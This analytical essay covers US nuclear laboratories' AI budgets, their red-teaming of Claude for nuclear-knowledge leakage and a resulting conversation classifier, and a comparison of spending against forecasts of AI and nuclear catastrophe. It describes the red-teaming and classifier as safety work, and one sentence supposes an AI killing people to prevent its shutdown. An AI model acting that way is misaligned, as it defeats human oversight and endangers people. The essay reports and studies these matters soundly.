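CAISI can draw on the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons laboratories, whose scientists have access to secrets that AI companies generally don't. These laboratories have taken on more AI work since 2024, but based on published budgets, most of it appears to be in addition to their nuclear work. NNSA requested $225 million for AI in FY2027, which is less than 1 percent of its budget and 20 percent less than it had for AI in FY2026.

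Reports on the subject often group three things together: AI that helps with nuclear work, tests of whether AI models reveal dangerous weapons knowledge, and AI for general science. Most of the new money the administration wants is for AI for general science, at laboratories that do not design weapons.

### What the weapons laboratories bring to AI

Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore design the nuclear parts of US warheads, and Sandia designs most of the other parts. All three also do a large share of the country's nuclear security work. In FY2025 they received $996 million from the nonproliferation account, about 42 percent of its total. The money pays for detection research, emergency response, and weapons experts who assess whether a crude terrorist bomb would work and how to disable it.

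This classified knowledge is the laboratories' main advantage in AI testing. An AI company can ask its model about nuclear weapons, but its staff may not know whether the answers are right, and the people who do know usually can't tell them. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* says a private company finds it hard to assess the risk alone because this information is so sensitive.

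The laboratories also have some of the world's most powerful computers. NNSA's administrator told Congress that the El Capitan supercomputer was still ranked the fastest in the world in 2025, with a peak of 1.8 quintillion calculations per second (Williams 2026, *Testimony Statement of The Honorable Brandon M. Williams*). Instead of exploding warheads to test them, NNSA uses such machines to judge whether they would work. Its scientists therefore have long experience deciding how far to trust a system they cannot fully test, although they understand warhead physics much better than anyone understands the inside of a large AI model.

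### AI for the nuclear mission

The Department of Energy's *Crosscuts*, a set of budget tables on subjects that several offices share, gives AI spending in millions of dollars:

| | FY2025 | FY2026 | FY2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons Activities | 118.3 | 219.8 | 161.6 |
| Nonproliferation account | 47.9 | 51.5 | 52.4 |
| Naval Reactors | 9.4 | 11.3 | 10.7 |
| All NNSA | 175.6 | 282.6 | 224.7 |
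| Office of Science | 274.0 | 372.7 | 370.4 |
| New Office of AI and Quantum | – | – | 1,200.0 |
| Whole department | 769.0 | 888.9 | 1,969.0 |

The figures include both new research and commercial AI tools for staff. The department's totals for FY2026 and FY2027 are a little low because its energy research agency, ARPA-E, had not yet settled its AI spending for those years.

On the weapons side, the money supports a group of pilot projects called AI for Nuclear Security, which would enter their second year in FY2027. NNSA expects several to go into early use that year. Williams also told Congress that AI and advanced computing would speed up the discovery of new materials and the design of weapons. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee has asked NNSA for a briefing on AI in weapons design.

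In nonproliferation, the laboratories are training AI models on data from years of detection research to help analysts find foreign weapons programs and monitor foreign stockpiles. They also want AI to pick out suspicious events faster in the data used to detect underground nuclear tests. AI makes up about 2.2 percent of the nonproliferation budget request, compared with 0.6 percent of the request for Weapons Activities.

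Counting all of NNSA's computing as AI would greatly overstate the change. NNSA requested $910 million for its Advanced Simulation and Computing program, about four times its AI total, and much of that pays for ordinary physics simulations. NNSA would also use its nonproliferation account to upgrade a classified supercomputer at Oak Ridge that models uranium centrifuges, a nuclear task it would need to do even without AI.

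### Testing AI models for nuclear risks

In its FY2025 request, published in early 2024, the Biden administration asked Congress for more money to "red team" a wide range of open-source and commercial AI systems, meaning that experts would try to make them fail or misbehave. The money was to come from the nonproliferation account, whose total request was 4.5 percent below the previous year's budget. Nikitin attributes the lower total mainly to reduced needs elsewhere in the account and to leftover money, so the decrease does not by itself show that AI was displacing nuclear work. The part of the account that deals with nuclear terrorism, which now includes AI testing, was due to grow by $33 million. Nikitin gives no separate sum for the AI tests.

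The Nuclear Threat Science program now does this work. It is developing a repeatable way to assess how much AI could help an adversary's nuclear program and whether AI tools could get around the rules that keep weapons information secret. The program's budget would rise from $148 million to $200 million in FY2027, a 35 percent increase.

Very little of that $52 million increase seems to be for AI. The department's AI table covers both this program's AI assessments and the detection research, but the nonproliferation account's AI total rises by only $0.9 million. Unless the laboratories cut AI spending elsewhere in the account, nearly all of the increase would go to the program's other work, such as experiments on nuclear materials and assessments of bomb designs.

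NNSA has described its work with Anthropic in more detail than its work with other AI companies. In April 2024 it began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in a top-secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for such an advanced model, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). NNSA later tested a newer version of Claude, in a pilot due to run until February 2025.

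According to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), NNSA drew up a list of warning signs from a year of red teaming. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into harmless and concerning ones. By August 2025, Anthropic had begun using it on a limited share of Claude's traffic and planned to share the method with other developers through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum.

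In preliminary tests the classifier was right 96 percent of the time. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reported that the tests used more than 300 artificial prompts, to protect users' privacy, and that NNSA checked the results. A few hundred invented prompts are weak evidence of how often the classifier will err across a very large number of real conversations. Most people who ask about nuclear physics are students, engineers or curious readers, so even a low rate of false alarms could make the few concerning conversations hard to find. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* offers some evidence from real use, reporting that the classifier caught test prompts from company staff who did not know it was running. That shows the classifier can catch deliberate tests, but it is little evidence of how often a careful adversary would escape detection.

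On 27 February 2026, the Trump administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (PBS NewsHour, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, 2026). President Trump gave agencies six months to phase out the company's products. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude without limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. An NNSA spokesperson told the trade newsletter Exchange Monitor that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's products (Salem, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, 2026).

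The order was about using Anthropic's products, which arguably doesn't include testing a model for dangers. NNSA's FY2027 request, released about a month later, still includes evaluations of advanced AI models but names no AI company, so it does not show whether NNSA kept testing Claude. If NNSA stopped, the government would know less about one of the most capable models for reasons unrelated to nuclear risk.

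### The Genesis Mission and the $1.2 billion request

President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. The order directed the Department of Energy to combine federal scientific data, supercomputers and AI models into one platform to speed up research. The mission covers energy, science and national security, so NNSA takes part, but most of the research the mission supports is unrelated to nuclear weapons. Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, directs the mission.

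In its FY2027 budget, the administration announced a $1.2 billion commitment to AI. The money would support seven AI supercomputers at Argonne and Oak Ridge, although *Department of Energy*, the White House's budget chapter on the department, describes the commitment as underlying nearly all of the department's efforts. Argonne and Oak Ridge are science laboratories, not weapons laboratories, but both do some nonproliferation work. The administration proposed to pay for the computers by repurposing money from the 2021 infrastructure law.

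Both chambers of Congress had rejected the $1.2 billion budget for a new Office of AI and Quantum by late November, according to Wilkinson (2026), *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funking*. Senate appropriators instead proposed up to about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three existing offices. The Department of Energy is operating at FY2026 funding levels under a continuing resolution that expires on 11 December. Without the new office, the department's AI spending in the FY2027 request would be $769 million, about 13 percent less than in FY2026.

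Genesis also has commitments of more than $5 billion from about 15 federal agencies and $2.5 billion from companies, in forms such as computing time and access to AI models. Gil told Wilkinson that the mission was still "limited by funding at the scale of the impact we ought to be having". Gil is an advocate for the program, but the gap between the request and the Senate's proposal supports his complaint.

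### Nuclear expertise for AI chips

The laboratories may also help to secure AI hardware. In its May 2026 report on the FY2027 spending bill, the House Appropriations Committee encouraged NNSA to prioritize sharing the laboratories' knowledge of tamper-resistant systems with AI hardware makers. It suggested doing this through public-private partnerships, joint research agreements and prize competitions.

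Weapons designers have reason to build electronics that outsiders cannot alter undetected. AI chips with similar protection could be harder to modify after sale, and a future agreement to limit AI development might depend on inspectors being able to trust what chips report about their own location or use. The committee did not order this application. The Congressional Research Service mentions no money for the transfer, and the same bill would give NNSA 17 percent less than it requested.

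NNSA specialists funded through the nonproliferation account already help the government write export controls for semiconductors and the machines that make them. This applies an old nonproliferation method to a new technology. NNSA requested $49.2 million for the wider group of supply-chain and export-control activities that includes this work, 1 percent more than in FY2026.

### What the budgets show about diversion

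In the FY2027 request, civilian science comes closest to a swap of other research for AI. The Department of Energy's *Organization Summary* lists a $1.11 billion cut to the Office of Science next to the new $1.2 billion for AI and Quantum. The White House attributes the science cut to ending climate research and spending less on ITER, an international fusion experiment, and the AI money has a different source. Even so, the administration was plainly willing to fund less of other science and more AI. House appropriators were unwilling to make that tradeoff and offered the Office of Science $8.53 billion, $275 million more than in FY2026, according to Hill Heat's *Overview of the Department of Energy’s Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026).

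The nuclear security budget shows no such shift of money to AI. NNSA wants to cut its nonproliferation programs by $194 million, while AI spending in the whole account would grow by $0.9 million. Even if all of that increase came from those programs, it would explain less than half a percent of the cut. The Department of Energy does not attribute any of the reductions to AI. Its vaguest explanation is for nuclear forensics research, which would lose $7.8 million so that NNSA could prioritize other research. But the program that includes much of the AI research on detection would also lose $3.8 million, and the increases would go to detecting nuclear explosions and preserving expertise in subjects such as uranium enrichment.

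The three weapons laboratories would receive $965 million from the nonproliferation account in FY2027, $31 million less than in FY2025. Los Alamos alone would lose more than $31 million, because its plutonium-processing operation is moving to Weapons Activities. To the extent that another mission is taking over nonproliferation work, then, it is warhead production. Excluding plutonium work, the three laboratories' funding would rise by about 3 percent over the two years, somewhat less than inflation.

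One budget line at Livermore is more consistent with diversion. The Department of Energy's *Laboratory Table* (2026) shows the laboratory's simulation and computing budget falling from $297 million in FY2025 to $238 million in FY2026, while AI spending in Weapons Activities rose by $102 million. AI may have replaced some conventional simulation. But it is at least as likely that payments for El Capitan were ending, and both the Livermore line and AI spending would fall in FY2027. Livermore's overall budget for weapons research would grow by 13 percent that year.

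Officials and lawmakers have mostly discussed competition between nonproliferation and nuclear weapons, rather than between nuclear security and AI. Defending NNSA's balance between warheads and nonproliferation, Williams told the House Armed Services subcommittee that people too often present nonproliferation as competing with deterrence, and said this "could not be further from the truth". The Congressional Research Service's summary of five hearings on the FY2027 request lists members' questions about plutonium, rising weapons costs and cuts to nonproliferation, but none about AI drawing money from nuclear security. In their written reports, House appropriators and the Senate Armed Services Committee urged NNSA to do more for Genesis.

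The public record cannot show whether scientists have moved to AI work. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the Department of Energy lost 3,050 federal employees in 2025, and the federal workforce of its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) also shrank. But contractors employ most of the laboratories' researchers, so these losses don't show whether weapons physicists now work on AI. Budgets can also overstate or understate the shift. A team that has used machine learning for years may start calling its project AI when that attracts money, and an expert may spend more time on AI while the budget line stays the same.

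This matters most for testing AI models, because few people have the necessary knowledge. NNSA says it wants to keep experts who can apply nuclear science to AI, and those same experts assess terrorist bomb designs and respond to emergencies. A few dozen of them could shift much of their time to AI without visibly changing a $2.4 billion account, and only the laboratories' internal records of staff hours would show it.

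## Does spending match estimated risk?

Private donors give about 43 times as much to AI safety as to nuclear risk reduction, while governments spend about 27 times as much on nuclear risk reduction as on their AI institutes. By most published estimates of the two risks, donors therefore spend more per percentage point of AI risk, and governments spend more per percentage point of nuclear risk. Their combined spending per point is clearly higher for nuclear risk if the aim is to prevent human extinction, but may be about equal for both if the aim is to prevent a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity.

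### Estimates that cover both risks

Few sources estimate both risks on the same scale. In the 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2120 at 10 percent from AI and 0.1 percent from nuclear war. Ord defines existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose control of their fate. The estimates are one person's judgments, and *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's warning that they are meant only "to show the right order of magnitude".

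From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran a tournament with 89 superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests) and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons and other dangers. Participants made their own forecasts, argued in teams, wrote down their reasons and revised their forecasts. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to reward it, so the organizers paid people partly for predicting what other participants would say. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the results, reported that four months of discussion barely moved either group toward the other.

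Forecasters in the tournament estimated the risk of two outcomes separately. The first was the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within a five-year period, or over 800 million people at today's population. The second was extinction, which included a fall in population below 5,000. The table gives median forecasts for 2100 from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* and its companion post on AI, with Ord's figures for comparison.

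| Outcome and forecasters | Nuclear | AI | More likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death of a tenth, superforecasters | 4% | 2.13% | Nuclear, 1.9 times |
| Death of a tenth, experts | 8% | 12% | AI, 1.5 times |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.074% | 0.38% | AI, 5 times |
| Extinction, experts | 0.55% | 3% | AI, 5 times |
| Existential catastrophe by 2120, Ord | 0.1% | 10% | AI, 100 times |

The expert rows combine different people, 13 nuclear specialists and about 30 AI specialists, each forecasting their own subject.

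Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity but less likely to kill everyone. Dividing their medians suggests that about 1 in 54 nuclear catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with 1 in 6 AI catastrophes. Forecasters pointed out that a nuclear war would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere and leave survivors in remote places. How many would then starve depends on the severity of nuclear winter (the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause), which participants disagreed about sharply. An AI system might use up resources that all people need, or kill people to stop them from shutting it down.

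The ranking also depends on how far ahead the forecast looks. Superforecasters estimated a 0.5 percent chance that nuclear weapons would kill a tenth of humanity by 2030, 50 times their estimate of 0.01 percent for AI. Experts also considered nuclear weapons the greater danger up to 2030, at 1 percent against 0.35 percent for AI, but they put AI ahead by 2050, at 5 percent against 3.4 percent for nuclear weapons.

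### Later surveys

The Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people before 2045 (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*). The median estimate was 5 percent among experts and 1 percent among superforecasters. A sample of the American public said 10 percent. The death threshold is about 80 times lower than in the 2022 tournament, so these figures cannot simply replace the earlier ones.

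The most recent comparable survey on AI ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and used the same threshold as the tournament, the death of a tenth of humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert put the chance of AI causing this by 2100 at 2 percent if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. "Rapid" means that by 2030 AI can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks. Experts attributed roughly 30 percent of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is slow and about two-thirds if it is rapid.

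The largest survey of AI researchers dates from 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 researchers estimated the probability of AI causing extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment." The median estimate was 5 percent, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2 percent. The question is closer to Ord's definition than to the tournament's, and it did not ask for a date.

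Several recent surveys are easy to misread as estimates of the same thing:

- Aylward, Engelke and colleagues (2026), in *Welcome to 2036*, surveyed 447 strategists and foresight specialists in late 2025, and 22 percent expected someone to use a nuclear weapon within ten years. That is the share of people who expect it, not a 22 percent probability, and a single weapon would count.
- *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 AI experts about 24 risks. They gave 18 of them more than a 10 percent chance of catastrophe by 2030, but a catastrophe could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.
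- Samotsvety (2024), a forecasting group, put the chance of more than a million deaths in any one year of the next ten at 10 percent for AI and 12 percent for a world war. The war need not be nuclear, and a world war caused by AI would count toward both figures.

### Spending per percentage point

A simple measure makes the funding and the forecasts comparable:

spending per point = annual spending ÷ estimated probability in percentage points

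If donors give $30 million a year and the probability is 4 percent, they spend $7.5 million per percentage point. When the probability is below 1 percent, the amount per point is larger than the spending itself, so $37 billion per point for nuclear extinction does not mean that anyone spends $37 billion.

For nuclear risk, the calculation uses $30 million from private donors and $2.7 billion from states. The state figure combines NNSA's nonproliferation account for FY2026, the IAEA's safeguards budget and the CTBTO's budget. It omits the Pentagon's cooperative threat reduction program, which has spent much of its money on biological threats, and everything other governments spend at home. For AI risk, the calculation uses $1.3 billion in private commitments for 2026 and $100 million for the British, American and Singaporean institutes. It omits AI companies' spending on safety because the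 amount is unknown.

The results are in millions of dollars per percentage point:

| Estimate | Private, nuclear | Private, AI | State, nuclear | State, AI | All, nuclear | All, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death of a tenth, superforecasters | 7.5 | 610 | 680 | 47 | 680 | 660 |
| Death of a tenth, experts | 3.8 | 110 | 340 | 8 | 340 | 120 |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 410 | 3,400 | 36,000 | 260 | 37,000 | 3,700 |
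| Extinction, experts | 55 | 430 | 4,900 | 33 | 5,000 | 470 |
| Existential catastrophe, Ord | 300 | 130 | 27,000 | 10 | 27,000 | 140 |

State spending per point is at least 14 times higher for nuclear risk than for AI in every row. Private spending per point is 8 to 81 times higher for AI in all four tournament rows, but higher for nuclear risk under Ord's estimates. Someone who accepts his estimates and wants spending to be proportional to risk would conclude that private donors give too little to AI relative to nuclear risk, even though they give AI 43 times as much.

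Any other pair of estimates can be tested using the ratios between the spending totals. Private spending per point of estimated risk is higher for AI unless AI is more than 43 times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause the outcome. State spending per point is higher for nuclear risk unless nuclear weapons are more than 27 times as likely as AI to cause it. When private and state spending are combined, spending per point is higher for nuclear risk until nuclear weapons are about twice as likely as AI to cause the outcome. Superforecasters' estimates for the death of a tenth of humanity are very close to that ratio, so combined spending per point is nearly equal for the two risks.

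### What changes the result

The finding about states is the hardest to overturn. Among the tournament's median forecasts for the two outcomes, only the superforecasters' figures for mass death by 2030 overturn it, because they made nuclear weapons 50 times as likely a cause as AI. Those forecasts predate most of the recent progress in AI. In 2026 the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe on this scale by 2030 at 0.08 percent even if progress is slow, eight times the superforecasters' figure. The finding holds if that estimate replaces the superforecasters' figure for AI.

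The comparison based on the combined total is much less stable. Using Manifund's higher count of $1.85 billion for private AI giving would put AI ahead in spending relative to risk, based on the superforecasters' estimates of mass death. So would pairing the nuclear experts' 8 percent with the 2 percent that AI experts gave in 2026 for slow progress. The AI experts' 10 percent for rapid progress would put nuclear ahead again. The comparison may therefore depend as much on how fast AI improves as on the budgets.

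Spending by AI companies could also change the result. For AI and nuclear spending to be equal relative to risk, the companies would need to spend about $2.7 billion a year on safety using the experts' estimates of mass death, or roughly $13 billion using their estimates of extinction. They may spend more than the lower figure. Counting US nuclear forces as risk reduction, on the theory that they deter war, would have the opposite effect, and nuclear spending would be much higher relative to risk in every combined row.

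Much of the nuclear money does not address the outcomes in the table. NNSA spends heavily on keeping bomb material from terrorists, but some forecasters ruled out terrorism as a cause of mass death on this scale because killing that many people would probably take hundreds of weapons. Counting only NNSA's arms control and research programs and the two verification bodies lowers state spending from $2.7 billion to about $1.35 billion. States still spend more per point on nuclear risk in every row, but combined spending per point is then almost twice as high for AI under superforecasters' estimates of mass death. Even this narrower sum includes research that would matter little in a crisis between the United States and Russia.

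### A forum estimate and its 2026 update

The ratio of nuclear to AI safety spending depends heavily on what is counted. An estimate posted on an online forum compared $4.04 billion for nuclear risk in 2020 with $79.8 million for AI safety research in 2023, a ratio of about 51 to 1. The AI figure excluded work inside companies. The writer later raised it to about $114 million to include some of that work, which lowered the ratio to about 35 to 1.

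The nuclear figure is less precise than it looks because it comes from a guess. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, had suggested that the world spends $1 billion to $10 billion a year on preventing nuclear war, after discounting money that mostly serves other aims. The writer treated these as the 5th and 95th percentiles of a lognormal distribution, which has a long upper tail, and used its mean. The median is lower, at about $3.2 billion. Readers objected that the guess wasn't based on an itemized budget. They also objected that government and private money pay for different things, so a large government total doesn't mean private work has enough funding.

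With $1.4 billion for AI in 2026, the ratio falls to about 3 to 1. Across the full range of the guess for nuclear spending, it could be from 7 to 1 in favor of nuclear risk to slightly in favor of AI. The difference in total funding is now smaller than the uncertainty about how to count it, though it seemed overwhelming a few years ago.

The writer combined the spending ratio with a separate judgment that AI was about 1.7 million times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction in the near term. By this calculation, AI posed nearly 60 million times as much extinction risk per dollar spent. Using 2026 spending lowers that figure to about 5 million. Changing the probabilities lowers it far more, to about 290 with Ord's estimates and about 15 with the superforecasters' extinction forecasts.

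### How much the estimates can bear

The forecasts rest on little evidence. Nuclear weapons have never killed a tenth of humanity, so most tournament forecasters started from a base rate of zero but disagreed about what to infer from it. Some counted near misses, such as the Cuban missile crisis, and guessed how likely each had been to end in war. One team found that the choice of base rate could change the answer by a factor of ten or more. Earlier surveys also show how poorly experts agree. Senator Lugar's 2005 survey of 79 specialists found a median estimate of a 20 percent chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. No attack happened, though that does not refute a 20 percent forecast. The survey's implied yearly risk was about 20 times what nuclear experts gave in 2022 for the much larger catastrophe of nuclear weapons killing a tenth of humanity.

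AI forecasts have even less history to draw on. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) states that there is no scientific way to determine the odds, and AI researchers have given estimates from 0 to 100 percent. Agreement among forecasts can also mislead. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) found that 241 AI models gave a median estimate of 10 percent, with most answers close to it, probably because the models had learned from the same published surveys.

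Estimates also depend on who is surveyed. People who came to a Harvard event on AI risk gave a mean estimate of 50.5 percent before it began, three times the researchers' mean. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* noted that 51 percent of the tournament's experts had dropped out, compared with 19 percent of superforecasters. About 42 percent of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that has long treated AI as a leading danger. The experts who stayed may have been unusually worried, although the same bias could have raised the nuclear estimates too.

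When the organizers asked members of the public for odds, such as 1 in a million, instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk fell by about six orders of magnitude. An employee of the institute thought the format would affect experts and superforecasters less, but the tournament did not test this. If asking for percentages inflated the estimates of both risks by the same factor, every figure in the extinction rows would be far too low, but the comparison between nuclear risk and AI would stay the same.

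Early results on forecasters' accuracy do little to show whose risk estimates to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* checked the 38 questions with known answers. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent. That is a reason to distrust the superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk, which depend on how fast they expect AI to advance. When told to assume human-level AI by 2070, they more than quadrupled their estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100. But across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy was not linked to any particular view of long-run risk.

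Time spans cause a more tractable problem. A probability over several years can be turned into an average yearly one:

yearly probability = 1 − (1 − total probability)^(1 ÷ number of years)

The experts' estimate of 5 percent over the 21 years to 2045 works out to about 0.24 percent a year, compared with 0.11 percent a year for their colleagues' estimate of 8 percent by 2100. The first rate is higher, as expected, because it is for a less extreme event. The conversion assumes that the risk is the same every year. This is a rough but usable assumption for nuclear war and a poor one for AI, because forecasters expect AI's dangers to grow as systems improve.

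Estimates also go out of date. In *The Precipice revisited*, Ord (2024) judged that the risk of nuclear war had risen since he wrote *The Precipice*, because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine and a possible new arms race. Even if his nuclear estimate doubled to 0.2 percent, AI would still be 50 times as likely to cause an existential catastrophe by his estimates, and private spending per percentage point of risk would still be slightly higher for nuclear risk.

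### When spending has already lowered the risk

A danger may look small because people have spent money on reducing it for decades. Forecasters estimate the risk that remains after treaties, inspections and guards have reduced it, so a successful program lowers the estimated risk and makes its budget look excessive. Suppose nuclear spending has halved the chance of mass death from 8 percent to the superforecasters' 4 percent. Measured against the original risk, combined spending would be $340 million per percentage point of risk instead of $680 million, about half the figure for AI.

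Nobody knows how much policy would reduce these risks, but forecasters think it would help. Nuclear experts in 2024 estimated that six measures together, including a secure crisis network between leaders, would halve the risk. In the 2025 survey, AI experts gave 18 risks more than a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, but only five if practical safeguards were in place.

The tournament also asked participants to imagine a world where nobody had yet spent anything on these risks, and to divide $50 billion among the risks. In the survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave nuclear risk the largest share and AI the second largest. When asked where to send an extra $10,000 in the existing world, they put AI first. These answers are consistent because a risk can warrant more total funding even if an extra dollar would be less useful there, since others already fund it. However, the answers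 date from 2022, when private donors gave AI safety far less than they do now.

### What the measure implies for the novelty explanation

If the novelty explanation is right, AI should attract more spending per point of estimated risk than nuclear weapons do. Private giving fits this on all the tournament's estimates, but government spending contradicts it. Neither donors' nor governments' spending is close to proportional to those estimates. Donors favor AI, and governments favor nuclear risk, by too much for small errors in the forecasts to explain.

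Changes over time give some further support to the idea that novelty attracts donors. In 2022 AI experts put the chance of mass death by 2100 at 12 percent, and in 2026 a different panel put it at 2 to 10 percent. Private AI funding grew many times over in those years, while the estimates did not clearly rise. But donors may rely on their own estimates, and those whose views are close to Ord's could reasonably see AI as underfunded, so disproportionate spending does not prove that novelty attracted the money.

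Spending in proportion to risk would also be the wrong policy, because the best use of money depends on how much risk the next dollar removes, and a large danger may be hard to reduce. The 2024 nuclear study allows a rough estimate of this for the crisis network. Experts thought that $500 million would raise the chance of establishing the network from 15 to 25 percent, and that the network would cut the risk, which they put at 5 percent, by a quarter. These estimates imply an expected reduction of 0.125 percentage points, or $4 billion per point. Superforecasters expected a smaller effect on a smaller risk, and their figures imply about $42 billion per point.

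## Does money follow novelty? Theories of public attention tested on the budgets

Funding in these two fields has not simply followed novelty. NNSA's core nonproliferation programs had about the same buying power in FY2023 as in FY2007, though the nuclear danger had become more familiar. AI safety received only about $9 million in 2017, when the idea was newer, compared with more than a billion dollars in commitments in 2026. A weaker version of the novelty explanation, in which private donors respond when a danger suddenly becomes prominent, fits AI giving better but is hard to tell apart from other explanations.

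Three bodies of research explain how people notice a danger and then lose interest in it. They cover the public and the government, not foundations, so applying them to private giving takes some guesswork.

### Downs: why the public loses interest

The economist Anthony Downs thought that public alarm about a problem usually follows a regular cycle and says little about changes in the problem itself. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, divided the cycle into five stages:

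1. Conditions are bad and some experts are alarmed, but the public has not noticed.
2. Dramatic events alarm the public, which is also confident that the problem can be solved quickly.
3. People realize that a solution would cost a lot, and that many of them benefit from the arrangements behind the problem.
4. Interest declines as people become discouraged, threatened or bored. By then another issue usually has a "more novel and thus more powerful claim" on their attention.
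5. The problem stays in the background, with occasional revivals. The agencies and programs that government set up at the peak almost always survive.

The fourth stage is close to the novelty explanation, but the fifth implies that government funding should settle above its starting level. Private giving that depends on current enthusiasm should fall further.

Downs was writing about domestic problems, and he expected the cycle mainly where a minority suffers, where the causes benefit many people or a powerful few, and where the problem is not exciting in itself. Nuclear war fits poorly because it would harm almost everyone and is harming nobody now. AI fits better because its users and developers benefit from the systems that create the risk. But Downs also thought conditions were usually worst before the public noticed, whereas AI systems have become more capable as attention has grown.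 Some of the added attention may therefore reflect greater danger.

Downs offered impressions but no data. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested his idea on 2,071 changes to US federal organizations between 1933 and 1982. Peters and Hogwood chose this measure because they reasoned that creating, merging or closing an agency takes an explicit decision. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. In five areas, including defense and welfare, activity was on average 66 percent higher after the peak than before it. Housing, which peaked in the 1940s, was an exception, with about as much activity after the peak as before.

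Peters and Hogwood also noted that Downs did not make clear whether government acts before or after the public realizes what a solution would cost. If it acts before, then by the time interest fades there is already an agency whose staff and clients can defend its budget.

### Baumgartner and Jones: long calm, then a jump

The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones base their theory of punctuated equilibrium on the fact that a government can't consider every issue at once. It leaves most of them to small groups of officials, legislators and lobbyists, who adjust last year's policy slightly. Occasionally an issue reaches the President and the whole of Congress, and policy can then change a great deal in a short time. The new agencies and rules remain after the politicians have turned to other issues.

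*Essays on Policy Dynamics* (Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues, 2006) gives the example of US crime policy. In the late 1960s, press coverage, public concern and congressional hearings rose together. Congress passed a major crime law in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. How an issue is described in public also matters. Specialists controlled civilian nuclear power while people associated it with economic progress, and began to lose control when opponents associated it with danger.

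Their test of the theory uses yearly budget changes after inflation:

yearly change = (this year's budget − last year's budget) ÷ last year's budget

Budget changes would form a bell curve if officials adjusted spending continuously to many small pieces of news. If they instead ignore most news and sometimes react strongly, there should be more changes near zero, more very large ones and fewer in between than in a bell curve. Baumgartner (2012), in *Discrediting the Status Quo*, plotted almost 4,000 changes in about 60 categories of US spending from 1947 to 2008. Most were between −5 and +15 percent, but some increases exceeded 150 percent.

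A statistic called kurtosis summarizes this shape:

kurtosis = average of (change − mean)⁴ ÷ [average of (change − mean)²]²

Kurtosis measures how far a budget's changes are concentrated in a few years, not how much the budget moves overall. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3, and a distribution with a narrow peak and heavy tails has a higher one. Suppose that over 100 years a budget rises by 2 percent in 49 years, falls by 2 percent in another 49, rises by 50 percent once and falls by 50 percent once. The kurtosis of its annual changes is about 43. A budget that moved by 7.3 percent every year, with rises and falls equally common, would have about the same variance but a kurtosis of only 1.

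*Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions* (Jones, Sulkin and Larsen, 2003) compared 15 datasets, including elections, laws, budgets and stock prices. It found that change was more concentrated in bursts in institutions where decisions are harder to make. Federal budgets, which need the agreement of both chambers and the President, had especially heavy tails.

The theory therefore predicts that nonproliferation budgets will barely change for years and then jump, with larger jumps in single programs than in the total. A foundation's board needs far less agreement to change its spending than Congress does, so foundation giving should adjust more smoothly.

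### Slovic: dread and unfamiliarity

The psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues studied what makes a hazard frightening. In a 1978 survey described in *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?*, people rated 30 activities and technologies on nine traits, including whether people accept the risk voluntarily, how well scientists understand it, how new it is, and whether it could kill many people at once. Ratings of several traits tended to rise and fall together. Researchers have repeatedly found three underlying factors: dread, unfamiliarity and the number of people exposed.

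Newness is only one of the nine traits, so a hazard can keep frightening people long after it stops being new. Nuclear power was rated at or near the worst end of the scale on all the undesirable traits. Experts, students and members of two community groups gave it similar ratings, and they considered its risks dreadful and unfamiliar.

According to *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, people dread nuclear war but think it fairly unlikely. Its effects are immediate and well known, so it should rank low on unfamiliarity.

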